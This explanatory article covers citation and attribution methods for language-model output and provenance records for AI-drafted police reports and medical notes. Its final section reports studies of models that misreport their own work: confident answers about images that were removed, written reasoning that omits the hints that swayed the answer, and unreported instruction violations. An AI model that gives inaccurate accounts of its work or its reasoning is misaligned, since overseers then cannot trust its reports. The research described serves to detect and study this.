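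Van Dort and Heuss could also make the model cite more or less often. Amplifying the relevant components by 20 per cent restored over 90 per cent of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. They suggest that citations may come from a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. If so, a citation would show that the document concerns the right subject, but would be much weaker evidence of where the answer came from.

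The evidence for this is incomplete. The researchers did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they cannot say how far the two processes overlap. Their unrelated documents were about other subjects, so matching names was enough to tell a useful document from a useless one. A document that mentioned Uganda without naming its capital would be a harder test. The result also comes from one small model with one short document, whereas research agents handle dozens of long ones.

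### A student who remembers the answer

A student remembers from a lecture that a treaty was signed in 1648. She writes the date in an essay, then finds a book that confirms it and cites that. The book is real and supports the date, but she didn't rely on it. It is hard to say what she did wrong. Lawyers often choose an argument before they look for precedents, and a judge who reads the precedents has no reason to care which came first. Likewise, a reader who checks the student's book will find the same support as if she had learned the date there.

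Most readers do not open the book, however. They take the citation as a sign that the claim came from a reliable place, and for them the order matters. Suppose one book in five gives a wrong date, and the student happens to remember the same wrong date. If she had opened one book at random and copied it, she would have had a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. Instead she opens up to five books and stops at the first that agrees with her. The chance that she finds one is

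1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent

Someone who misremembers a fact and then searches a large library for a citation will probably find a real source that supports the mistake and pass over the books that disagree. The same risk applies to a model that has misremembered something and has many documents to search.

Knowing whether a scribe relied on the source it cites also helps predict its next error. Suppose a scribe writes "No fever" out of habit, because most notes about rashes include it, and then links the line to the patient's answer. The citation is correct, but only because this patient happened to have no fever. With the next patient, the scribe might write the same words when nobody had asked. A hospital that checked only whether citations support their claims could rate the product highly until the habit produced an unsupported line.

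For a reader who opens the source, though, whether it supports the claim matters far more than whether the model relied on it. If the transcript contains the patient's answer, the doctor can safely use the line however the model produced it. Reliance matters more to people who have to judge a system before they can check its output, such as buyers, regulators and developers. They can partly test for it by removing the cited source and seeing whether the claim changes.

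### Whether citations earn trust

Citations can do harm if people trust a text more simply because it has them. Van Dort and Heuss cite a 2024 experiment by Sadeghi and colleagues as evidence that even misleading explanations increase trust in what an AI system tells people. That experiment concerned explanations of unreliable predictions in tasks where people find it hard to judge the result. Citations may have a similar effect, since they also seem to offer grounds for belief, but they give readers something to check. A direct test would show people the same answer with good citations, bad citations or none, and record how much they trusted it and whether they opened the sources.

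Specialists can miss fake references. Topaz had studied AI for 15 years, yet neither he nor several layers of reviewers noticed the invented reference in his own paper. Opening the source may not help if the reader only skims it. In Khan and Bhuyan's example, someone who followed the citation would find Heath Ledger's name at the end of the passage and might look no further.

A false claim that first appeared with bad citations can later be repeated with a good one. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper covered the KPMG report, and GPTZero found that ChatGPT and Gemini had started to cite it. If an assistant repeats one of the report's false case studies and cites KPMG, the citation is real, supports the claim and may well be the source the model used. The reader would have to follow KPMG's own references to discover the mistake, and GPTZero could not identify the source for 12 of them.

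## Methods that link sentences to sources

A reader checking a citation to a forty-page document still has to find the right paragraph. Researchers have built systems that link each sentence to the exact passage it is based on. Some make the link before the model writes, some while it writes and some afterwards. Others run the model again with part of its input missing, or search the model's training text. The timing of the link largely determines what it can prove.

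### Choosing passages before writing

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, divide the writing into three steps:

1. The model copies out the passages it needs, word for word. A program looks for each one in the source documents and discards any that it cannot find.
2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each planned sentence, and puts the groups in order.
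3. The model writes one sentence at a time, using the next group and the sentences it has already written.

If C is the next group and s₁ … sᵢ are the sentences so far, the model looks for the next sentence that maximises

p(sᵢ₊₁ | s₁ … sᵢ, C)

The group C then serves as the citation for that sentence, so nobody has to search for a source afterwards.

The researchers compared this method with ALCE, an earlier one that cites whole documents. They tested a version of the newer method that combined its second and third steps. Paid annotators judged whether each citation fully supported its sentence, and the researchers timed them.

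| Task and method | Sentences fully supported | Time to check a text | Cited text per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, whole documents | 89.3% | 47 seconds | 844 tokens |
| Summaries, chosen passages | 79.9% | 22 seconds | 75 tokens |
| Answers, whole documents | 87.6% | 59 seconds | 2,153 tokens |
| Answers, chosen passages | 94.4% | 35 seconds | 48 tokens |

Checking became much faster on both tasks, but the summaries were less well supported by their sources. A short passage contains less to support a sentence, and the model did not always keep to the passages it had chosen. The system marked these passages within the documents instead of cutting them out, so the model could still read the surrounding text. Of 109 sentences that annotators judged unsupported, about 42 per cent were partly supported, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence or the next one.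 A reader could find those details quickly, but a stricter system would have hidden the surrounding text.

A link made this way proves that the passage exists and that the model chose it before writing the sentence, but the sentence may still say something the passage doesn't support. In the telephone consultation, a model could select the patient's guess about the washing powder and then state it as fact by writing "Caused by new washing powder". The method also needs several calls to the model, which makes it slower and more expensive than writing the text in a single call.

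### Summaries of heart-failure records

Choosing material in advance is especially useful in hospitals, where one patient's record can contain hundreds of notes. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, did this for patients admitted with heart failure. They made a fixed list of what an admitting doctor needs to know, such as how well the patient's heart pumps, which diuretics they take and which heart procedures they have had. GPT-4o extracted the information on each item from each recent note. A second call to the model combined the extracts into a summary organized by the same list and flagged conflicts between notes.

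The references at the foot of the page give the type and date of each note cited in the summary. They show a doctor which note to check, but not which line. Some of the physicians who tried the summaries wanted to see a reference by hovering over the text, and the researchers leave clickable links for future work.

Eight physicians each answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, alternating between using the record alone and using it with a summary. They took 9.45 minutes on average with the summary and 10.30 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their accuracy was also similar, at 86.7 per cent with the summary and 88.1 per cent without it. Yet seven of the eight believed that the summaries would save them time. Physicians who relied on the summary for more of the questions finished faster, but they chose how much to rely on it, so the summary may not have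 been the cause.

The physicians relied on the summary alone to answer 82.7 per cent of the questions about past heart procedures, but only 27.6 per cent of those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drug. Verma and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to confirm something they can see than to trust that a missing fact is absent from the record. References are little help in confirming an absence, because there is no passage to cite.

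### Labels written with each sentence

A model can also produce its links as it writes. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to end each sentence with one or more labels, each giving a document, a sentence in that document and a relation. The relation is quotation, compression or inference, as in the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues. A line of the repaired note might read:

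Patient thinks new washing powder may be the cause. (transcript, sentence 14, compression)

The training data came from a public collection of questions, documents and long answers. GPT-4o proposed labels for each sentence of the answers. Three annotators removed badly formed examples, and three experts checked that the cited sentences supported the answer and that the relations were correct. The paper reports 12,540 instances for the first stage of training, 5,256 for the second and 4,838 for testing. These instances are probably individual links rather than whole answers, since the paper's other totals imply only about 2,900 answers.

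In the first stage, the model (Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters) learned to imitate the labelled answers. In the second, it wrote several answers to each question, a program scored them, and the training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score combines two rewards:

R = α · R_text + β · R_links

The weights α and β set the balance between them. R_text measures how closely the wording of each sentence matches the most similar sentence in the reference answer, and is zero if no sentence is similar enough. R_links compares the labels on matching sentences. If P is the share of the model's labels that are in the reference, and Q is the share of the reference labels that the model gave, the score for a sentence is

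F1 = 2PQ / (P + Q)

A label counts as correct only if all three of its parts are right. Suppose the reference cites two source sentences as quotations, and the model cites the same two but classifies one as an inference. Only one of the model's two labels is correct, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1/2.

The researchers compared GenProve with 14 other models. The table gives F1 out of 100 for some of them:

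| Model | All links | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 51.2 | 65.3 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44.6 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 57.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 32.5 | 48.7 | 7.7 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 14.8 | 3.6 |

Wei and colleagues emphasise the gap between quotation and inference, which is large for every model in the table, but GenProve found compression slightly harder than inference. Quotations made up about 63 per cent of the test links, which raised the overall score. When the researchers ignored sentences and relations and checked only whether the model had cited the right documents, GenProve scored 92.4. It could nearly always find the document, but often missed the exact sentence or mislabelled how the answer used it.

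The comparison favours GenProve, which was trained on data of the same kind, while the other models had only instructions and one example. The scoring also penalises valid links that are missing from the reference. This may explain why GPT-5 did so badly. Human raters gave its links 3.17 out of 5, slightly more than the 2.90 they gave GLM-4.5's, although GLM-4.5's F1 was more than twice as high as GPT-5's.

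The second stage of training barely improved the links, whose F1 was already 50.5 after the first. It mainly raised a judge model's overall rating, from 2.62 to 3.14 out of 5. Without the reward for wording, F1 rose to 60.3 but the answers became worse. Training a model only on the accuracy of its links could therefore make its text less useful, even if it became easier to trace.

The model also generates the labels, so they can be wrong in the same ways as the sentences. In one example, the answer correctly stated that koalas feed on eucalyptus leaves, but the label pointed to a sentence about koalas living in eucalyptus forests. A label doesn't prove that the source supports the sentence. It is useful mainly because it shows the reader where to look and what kind of check to make. Labels are least reliable for compression and inference, which are also the hardest to check.

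### Links to an agent's tool calls

An agent is a model that can use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. Its log records which tools it called, but not which result supports which sentence. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions about images, link every sentence to a specific tool call and the evidence it returned, and label each link with one of the same three relations.

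A verifier then checks each link. It asks whether the tool call took place, whether the cited evidence really came from it, and whether the evidence supports the sentence in the way the label claims. Each check scores 1 or 0, and the score for the link is the product of the three:

v = v_call × v_evidence × v_relation

The traceability score multiplies the scores for all the links, along with a check that the format is valid and that every sentence has a link. One bad link therefore reduces it to zero. The full reward is

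R = R_answer × R_trace × (w₀ + w₁ × calls cited / calls made)

R_answer is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and w₀ and w₁ are fixed weights. A correct answer with one invented link therefore earns nothing. The last term favours agents that make few unnecessary calls. In one example, the agent had to find when a motorcycle manufacturer began racing. After the first stage of training, it called a tool that reads text in images but never cited the result. After training with the reward, it skipped that call and still answered correctly.

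To build their training data, Yu and colleagues removed each piece of cited evidence in turn and checked whether the answer or its links changed. If nothing changed, they discarded the example. This partly tests whether the evidence mattered, but it also excludes facts that two sources establish independently. They kept 14,183 of 23,655 examples.

An ordinary version of the agent, trained to use the tools but not to link its sentences, answered 70.9 per cent of the 2,550 test questions correctly. Training on linked answers raised this to 73.6 per cent, and the reward stage raised it to 78.2 per cent. Total tool calls fell from 4,949 for the ordinary version to 3,486. The share of answers that passed the traceability test rose from 77.5 per cent before the reward stage to 93.6 per cent after it. These comparisons between versions of the agent are better than the paper's headline lead of 23.8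 percentage points over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Gemini had not been trained on this task.

The strict rule may have contributed less than it seems to. Without the traceability reward, 91.7 per cent of answers still passed the test, although F1 for the links fell from 90.5 to 82.8. Removing the reward for citing more of the calls lowered F1 more, to 79.3. The researchers did not report a version trained only on whether the answer was correct, so it is unclear how much of the improvement any similar training would have produced.

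The rule would also be much harsher on long texts. Answers in this dataset have fewer than three links on average. If each link independently had a 95 per cent chance of passing, an answer with three links would pass about 86 per cent of the time (0.95³), but a research report with 60 would pass less than 5 per cent of the time (0.95⁶⁰). Nearly every report would receive zero reward, and the model would have little to learn from. Rewarding each section separately might work better.

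Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a verified link does not prove that the model used the evidence internally. They used a judge model to help filter the data and assess traceability, so its mistakes may affect the results.

### Matching passages after writing

The simplest way to add links is to wait until the text is finished. A typical program works like this:

1. It splits the text into claims.
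2. It searches the source record for the passages most similar to each claim, in wording or in meaning.
3. A judge model or a smaller classifier decides whether any of those passages supports the claim.
4. The program links the claim to the best passage, or flags it if none is good enough.

Matching sentences to sources after the text is written works on any text, including text written by a person, and requires no access to the model. It can be difficult when a claim depends on several passages together. A record with 500 sentences contains 124,750 possible pairs, and a program that considers one sentence at a time may miss the pair that supports the claim. Slobodkin and colleagues point out that the number of combinations is a problem for matching in general. Choosing the passages before writing the text avoids this problem.

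Similarity can also mislead if the third step is weak. For the sentence "Examination shows a raised red rash", the most similar line in the transcript might well be the clinician's remark that she could not examine the patient. A program that stopped at the second step would link the invented examination to that remark, even though the remark disproves it.

Even a perfect matcher could not show which passage the model relied on, because it compares only the finished text with the source record. If a scribe wrote "No fever" by default, the matcher would still link it to the patient's answer, just as if the scribe had taken it from there, so matching cannot detect post-rationalisation.

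*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to make it. For example, a passage that the model misread can cause a statement without supporting it.

### Removing parts of the input

If a passage caused a sentence, taking the passage away should make the sentence less likely. ContextCite tests this by running the model on many incomplete versions of its input. The researchers divide the input into *d* parts, usually sentences, and use a list of ones and zeros, v = (v₁, …, v_d), to record which parts they kept. The method has four steps:

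1. Choose many random versions of v, with each part as likely to stay as to go.
2. For each version, compute f(v), the probability that the model would write the original sentence from the remaining input.
3. Convert each probability to a scale without upper or lower limits, using g(v) = log(f(v) / (1 − f(v))).
4. Find the weights that best predict g(v) from the parts that were present.

The prediction is a simple sum:

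g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_dv_d

Here b is the value with every part removed, and each weight w estimates how much one part raises or lowers the result. The fitting method, called Lasso, sets many weights to zero, which suits this task because a sentence usually depends on only a few parts of the input. It also needs fewer runs. In one of the researchers' examples, 32 runs were enough for an input of 98 sentences, whereas removing each sentence separately would have taken 98.

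The example below applies the method to S3, "Caused by new washing powder", in the invented consultation. For simplicity, only two passages vary: the patient's guess about the powder and their remark about starting amoxicillin. All probabilities are invented.

| Guess present | Amoxicillin present | Probability of S3 | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Yes | No | 0.25 | −1.10 |
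| No | Yes | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| No | No | 0.00133 | −6.62 |

These values fit the formula

g = −6.62 + 5.52 × guess − 0.29 × amoxicillin

The large positive weight shows that the model relied heavily on the patient's guess. The small negative weight means that the mention of amoxicillin made the sentence slightly less likely. So S3 came from the transcript, but the model stated a guess as fact. A matcher that links only supporting text would find nothing to link to S3, while this method would show the clinician the remark that the model misused.

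The result for S2, the invented examination, might be different. If removing the passages, separately or together, hardly changed its probability, the sentence probably came from the model's training, its instructions or the words already in the note. ContextCite keeps the earlier part of the note in place when it tests a sentence, so S1, which mentions a rash, could still prompt the model to write S2 even after every mention of the rash had been removed from the transcript.

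Adding up separate effects does not always work. If the patient mentions the powder twice, removing either mention may change little, although removing both would make S3 very unlikely. Random removal sometimes takes out both, so it can reveal an influence that removing one passage at a time would miss. But a single weight for each passage cannot describe the overlap exactly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the sum was often accurate in tests with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles. A clinician's reasoning could be harder to approximate, because two facts may matter only in combination.

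The method needs the model's probabilities and its full input, which a doctor using a commercial scribe usually won't have. It measures the probability of one exact wording, so if the model switched to "Due to new washing powder", the score would fall even though the meaning had not changed. It also requires many more runs of the model for each sentence. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for a related method, which removes one source at a time, by using a smaller model to discard unlikely sources first. Using a smaller model or discarding more sources makes the process faster but less accurate.

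Causal links are useful even though they do not show that a passage supports a statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the passages that caused it do not also support it. They found that a model was much better at checking its own statements when it was given the passages that caused them. A scribe's developer could run the same check on a sample of notes and look for sentences that no part of the transcript affected.

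### Tracing text to the training data

If no part of the input affected a sentence, the sentence may come from the text the model was trained on. Most companies do not publish that text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes it for its OLMo models, and its tool OLMoTrace searches it for long passages that match a model's output word for word. The user can then open the documents that contain those passages.

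A match proves that those words were in the training data. It doesn't prove that the model wrote them because of that document, for several reasons:

- Common phrases appear in many documents. If 10,000 clinical notes contain "Examination shows a raised red rash", the model would almost certainly write the same sentence without any one of them.
- The words may have come from the input. A model that copies a sentence from a transcript will match any training document that happens to contain the same sentence.
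- A model can put together a familiar phrase from patterns it learned elsewhere.

A search for exact matches can also miss a document that taught the model a fact, because the model may state that fact in other words. Still, a match can be a useful clue. If a sentence in a note has no support in the transcript but appears often in the training data, the model may well have used a stock phrase.

Influence estimates try to measure the cause directly. The influence of a training document z on a sentence s is the difference that leaving z out of the training data D would make:

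influence(z, s) = log p(s | trained on D) − log p(s | trained on D without z)

Removing a document from the training data is the same idea as removing a passage from the input, but it would mean retraining the model for every document, which takes far too much computation for a large model. Researchers therefore approximate the effect. One approach uses the same kind of weighted sum as ContextCite, with training examples in place of passages. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) cites this as one of several successful uses of the technique. The accuracy of the result depends on the approximation, which is hard to check on a model too large to retrain.

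Even an accurate estimate of influence could be hard to interpret. Each of the 10,000 notes might have almost no influence on the stock phrase about the rash, although the model would never have learned the phrase without the group. A developer would learn more from the combined influence of all notes with an examination section than from a ranked list of single documents. The transcript would be more useful than either to a doctor who wants to know whether anyone examined this patient.

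### Links and missing evidence

Wei and colleagues warn that links can create a "false sense of completeness". A model may cite the right sentences with the right relations and still leave out evidence that points the other way. In the repaired note about the rash, all four sentences could link correctly to the transcript, giving the note perfect citation precision and recall, even though it reported only six of the ten facts. A doctor could open every link without learning about the amoxicillin or the possible childhood reaction to penicillin.

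## Records of how a text was made

If a doctor learns that the note about the rash left out the amoxicillin, the signed note won't show why. The model may never have mentioned the drug, or the clinician may have deleted it by accident while correcting the draft. To find out which happened, the doctor needs the model's original draft, if anyone kept it.

A provenance record is a stored account of how a text was made. A full one contains the inputs, the model version, the drafts, the edits and the names of the people who made them.

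### Entities, activities and agents

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general format for such records. PROV describes the history of a document with three kinds of item. An entity is a thing, such as a recording or a draft. An activity, such as transcription, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. PROV also has standard names for the relations between these items. For example, an activity "used" one entity, and another entity "was generated by" that activity.

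Suppose that an officer stops a man outside a shop, and the officer's body camera records the words "Put your hand down!" Software drafts the report and the officer corrects it. A simple PROV record of this invented case would contain three activities:

| Activity | Entities used | Entity generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Recording | Transcript | Speech-recognition program |
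| Drafting | Transcript, instructions | Draft | Language model |
| Editing | Draft | Signed report | Officer |

The signed report states that the man raised his fist. The record can answer three questions about that sentence:

- What went in? The transcript contains the order to put the hand down, but no mention of a fist.
- What did the model write? The draft has "The man raised his hand", which the model inferred from the order.
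- What did a person change? The officer replaced "hand" with "fist".

A defence lawyer who has only the signed police report cannot tell whether the fist it mentions came from the officer, who saw the man, or from a program that had only the words spoken. The transcript shows that nobody mentioned a fist aloud, but the lawyer needs the program's draft to tell whether the program or the officer added it.

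Errors can enter at any of the three steps. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* mentions a report from Utah in which an officer reportedly turned into a frog, because the input included a film playing in the background. In a test at Carnegie Mellon University, the input recorded that an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility but gave no reason, and the generated report claimed that the victim had refused. The model introduced that error, which anyone could find by comparing the input with the draft.

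Even a complete provenance record cannot show whether the man raised a fist, because the officer's memory is not part of the record. It also shows what the officer changed but not what the officer read, so a sentence left unaltered from the draft may have been checked carefully or not at all.

### What Draft One keeps

According to Police1, the lawyer Eric Atstupenas told agencies at the 2026 police chiefs' conference to be ready for three questions about any AI-assisted report: who wrote it, whether anyone reviewed it, and whether the agency could prove how it was created. Agencies that used Axon's Draft One in 2025 would have had trouble answering the first and third questions.

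After editing a Draft One report and signing an acknowledgement, the officer can copy the text into the police force's records system. EFF found in its 2025 investigation that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. The software kept neither the first draft nor any later version, so no file showed which words came from the model. If an officer generated several drafts from one recording, nobody could later check whether they differed.

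EFF based this on user manuals, police emails, software settings and other public records. It also found two kinds of log, one listing basic actions on a particular report and the other listing an individual officer's activity. Both record that someone requested a draft or signed the acknowledgement, but they don't contain the draft. EFF found no function for exporting a list of all the reports that had used Draft One, so an auditor might have to go through the logs officer by officer.

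Whether an agency could find its own AI-assisted reports depended on whether they carried a disclosure. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required one at the bottom of each report, and by searching for the words "draft one" it found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no such requirement and told EFF that they could not produce a list. Axon could identify the reports from its own records. When a small Colorado department struggled with a similar request from a journalist, an Axon representative said that the company tracked which reports used Draft One, and exported the data for the department.

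At a recorded round table, Axon's senior product manager for generative AI said the company discards the drafts "by design" and explained that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers and prosecutors. Another Axon manager compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to keep every version of a report typed by hand.

The comparison is partly fair, since an officer's abandoned sentences rarely help anyone and a rule that made police save every keystroke would produce a great deal of useless material. But all the versions of a typed report come from the person who will testify about it. EFF replies that with Draft One, the first version comes from a company's software and the second from the officer. Without the first draft, an officer confronted with a false sentence could blame the software and nobody could show otherwise. An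 honest officer also could not prove that an error was the model's.

In Axon's own paper, Kulkarni and colleagues instead describe the product as a way to strengthen transparency and accountability, and they rely on the officer having to edit every INSERT marker and sign the result. Those steps happen before submission and leave very little record for anyone who asks later. They can also fail. EFF reports that Axon told the Colorado department about a bug that, on at least three occasions, had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

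### Ninety-two supervisors who could not tell

Losing the draft might matter less if experienced readers could recognise a model's prose. Adams and colleagues tested this with 92 officers of the rank of sergeant or above, who had spent an average of 21.8 years approving reports. The reports came from an earlier randomised trial. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group that opposes such software, there were 80 reports, 20 of which officers had written with Draft One. The reviewers produced 354 ratings, about four each, without knowing which reports had involved AI.

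The supervisors could not tell the AI-assisted reports from the others. Their detection score was 0.50, which means that a reviewer shown one report of each kind would do no better than chance at picking the AI-assisted one. Software measured the AI-assisted reports as more complex and harder to read, but the supervisors' ratings did not reflect that difference. The supervisors also approved about 22 per cent of the reports in each group.

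The reviewers had to classify whole reports. A court may need to know where one sentence came from, and the result gives no reason to think that reading would reveal that either. The officers in the trial may have rewritten some drafts so thoroughly that little of the model's text remained. That would excuse the reviewers' failure, but the finished reports would then no longer contain evidence of how they were written.

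The reviewers did rate the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, puts the effect at a drop from roughly the 50th percentile to the 36th. This is modest evidence. The p-value was 0.038, for one of six qualities that the study measured, and if six independent tests compared identical groups, the chance that at least one would fall below 0.05 is

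1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 per cent

All six estimates were in the same direction. If they were independent and each direction were equally likely, this would happen about 3 per cent of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). But the same people rated the same reports on every quality, so the estimates are not independent. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to the raters.

Kulkarni and colleagues got more favourable results with 24 experts and 113 pairs of reports. On a five-point scale, reports written with Axon's system scored 4.20 for terminology, against 3.97 without it, and 4.05 for coherence, against 3.75. Scores for completeness, neutrality and objectivity were about the same. The results did not include accuracy, so they are compatible with the other study, in which the reports seemed less reliable to experts.

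Supervisors gave the AI-assisted reports low ratings for accuracy and rated them as less complete, as one would expect from software that works only from a transcript, but approved them as often as the rest. The approval rates suggest that the ACLU is wrong to conclude from the low accuracy ratings that experienced managers are not fooled.

### Laws in Utah and California

Utah acted first. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as S.B. 180, requires police agencies to adopt a policy on generative AI. If an officer uses generative AI to create any part of a report, the report must carry a disclaimer and its author must certify that they checked it for accuracy. The law took effect on 7 May 2025, according to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 180*. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 205*, a bill introduced in January 2026, proposed extending the disclaimer to other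 "artificial intelligence technology".

California's S.B. 524 goes much further. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence*. Section 13663 of the California Penal Code requires every agency to have a policy that AI-assisted reports must name each AI program used and state prominently that "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign the report to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

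The other duties concern the records the agency keeps, and the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson summarises them in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio that went into the report. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, which should make it harder to treat a model's mistake as something the officer once claimed.

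The table compares these laws with the logs that EFF found in Draft One in July 2025.

| Question | Draft One's logs, July 2025 | Utah, S.B. 180 | California, S.B. 524 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a model help? | Yes, one report or officer at a time | Yes, in the report | Yes, in the report |
| What went in? | Not shown | Not required | The video and audio used |
| What did the model write? | Not shown | Not required | The first draft |
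| What did a person change? | Not shown | Not required | Found by comparing the first draft with the report |

While the California bill was still before the legislature, EFF pointed out that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply with it. A California agency therefore needs a version of Draft One that saves the first draft, or some other way to save it.

Even California's record has gaps. If an officer generates three drafts and edits the third, the first draft will not show what the model contributed to the report. Keeping the camera footage also doesn't preserve the model's input, which was a transcript. If the transcript turned "didn't hit him" into "did hit him", someone would have to rerun the speech recognition to discover the error, and a newer program might not reproduce it. An agency that wants to locate errors should keep the transcript and every draft the officer worked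 from.

A record kept by one product also misses text from elsewhere. Police1 mentions litigation over immigration enforcement in Chicago in which evidence emerged that at least one federal agent had used ChatGPT in preparing a use-of-force report. Draft One's logs don't record when an officer pastes in text from a chatbot. Ferguson cites a news investigation that found police in Lafayette and Fort Collins, Colorado, had deliberately turned off their software's default disclosures.

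Records help only if someone consults them, and Ferguson doubts that many people will. He writes that more than 95 per cent of criminal cases end in plea bargains, and that for minor offences the report may be the basis of every decision from the charge to the sentence. In such cases, perhaps nobody will ever compare the report with the footage.

### Disclosure without a record

In November 2026, an Arizona commissioner gave limited weight to an arrest narrative written with AI assistance. The officer had acknowledged using the AI tool Draft One and reviewing the report in detail, so the commissioner knew that a model had helped but not how much.

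The commissioner had a harder case the same month. ABC15 reports that a state trooper had arrested a driver for driving under the influence and written the report with a different product, Truleo. According to the disclosure, the facts rested solely on the officer's account. But the trooper had not attached the original account, so the commissioner could not tell whether the officer or the software had written the factual allegations. He found no probable cause and released the driver.

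The Maricopa County Attorney's Office responded to such concerns by drafting a longer disclosure for officers. In the draft, the officer declares that they supplied all the facts and used AI only for help with grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity. This would be false for most Draft One reports, because the model takes the facts from the recording and writes the first version, though it might suit a program that tidies up an officer's notes. The declaration also rests only on the officer's word. No disclaimer could have given the commissioner something to compare with the report, as the trooper's original notes would have.

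His view may not be common. The Gilbert police, who made the November arrest described in the Draft One report, said they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised these concerns.

### Corrected drafts in England and Wales

In England and Wales, prosecutors list relevant material that they do not plan to use as evidence on a schedule of unused material, so that the defence knows it exists. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) argues that a draft witness statement belongs on this schedule if a model invented part of it, even if somebody corrected the error before the witness signed.

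Their example comes from Hertfordshire, where the police tested a tool that turned interviews with victims of domestic abuse into written statements. One draft said a woman was of average height with brown hair, although nobody had described her in the interview. If the police delete that line and their duty to disclose requires them to hand over the draft, a defence barrister can suggest that the witness gave a description and then withdrew it, which could damage an honest witness.

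A fuller record would protect both sides. If the file attributes the draft to the model and includes the recording of the interview, anyone can check that the witness never mentioned the woman's hair. Keeping fewer records would not be a good solution, since the defence might miss a draft that really shows a witness changing her account.

Calder and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on whether police must record, store and list such drafts. In the Hertfordshire trial, having to disclose every version of the transcript and statement added to the work of disclosure officers and prosecutors, at a time when the Crown Court already has a record backlog of cases. A long series of drafts could also make it look as if the police had shaped the witness's account. The instructions given to the model raise similar issues, because a court may ask whose version of events the statement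 tells.

Records can also protect officers. Two officers' statements about the same incident are often alike, and Calder and colleagues warn that a model could make them nearly identical. A barrister might then present the similarity as collusion. Separate recordings and drafts would help show whether it came from the officers or the software.

Such records can also help identify the cases affected when an officer is suspected of misusing AI. In June 2026 Derbyshire's police announced a criminal investigation into an allegation that an officer had perverted the course of justice by using AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases", as Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports. The force removed the officer from frontline duties but made no arrests at that stage, and it did not explain what the material was. The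 allegation remains unproven. The Crown Prosecution Service told the Press Association that it was contacting defence teams and courts that might be affected, according to Murphy-Johns (2026), in *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’*. That requires working out which cases involved AI. A force with searchable records could quickly list them, at least for the tools it controls, while one in Lafayette's position would have to look through its files or rely on the officer's memory.

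### A model's account of its own work

Someone without a record might ask the model what it read and did, but the model can generate a statement that it read a file whether or not anything opened the file. A program's log entry, by contrast, exists because the program opened the file and logged the event. If the question comes a month later in a new session, the model has no access to the earlier work unless somebody supplies it.

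*Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports a test in which OpenAI removed every image from a set of questions about charts and put the questions to its models anyway. The older model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9 per cent of the time. Anyone with a log of the inputs could have seen in every case that there was no image.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning looks more like a record because it appears during the work. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it reports what influenced the answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, they inferred that it had used the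 hint and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39 per cent.

Both models are old, and newer ones may disclose more. The experiment also used hints that a model might have reason to leave out. Still, it shows that a plausible chain of reasoning can omit what changed the answer, just as a correct citation can point to a source the model never used. In Afendulev and colleagues' experiment, the model's account of its source followed a transplanted internal state, which suggests that such reports depend on something inside the model. They can therefore serve as evidence, but they need corroboration.

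Training may improve a model's record of how it produced a text. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 that writes a separate statement after its answer, listing the instructions it had to follow and reporting where it fell short. The training rewards this statement only for honesty, and reporting a fault does not lower the reward for the answer, so there is less incentive to hide faults. Across OpenAI's tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to report it 4.4 per cent of the time on average.

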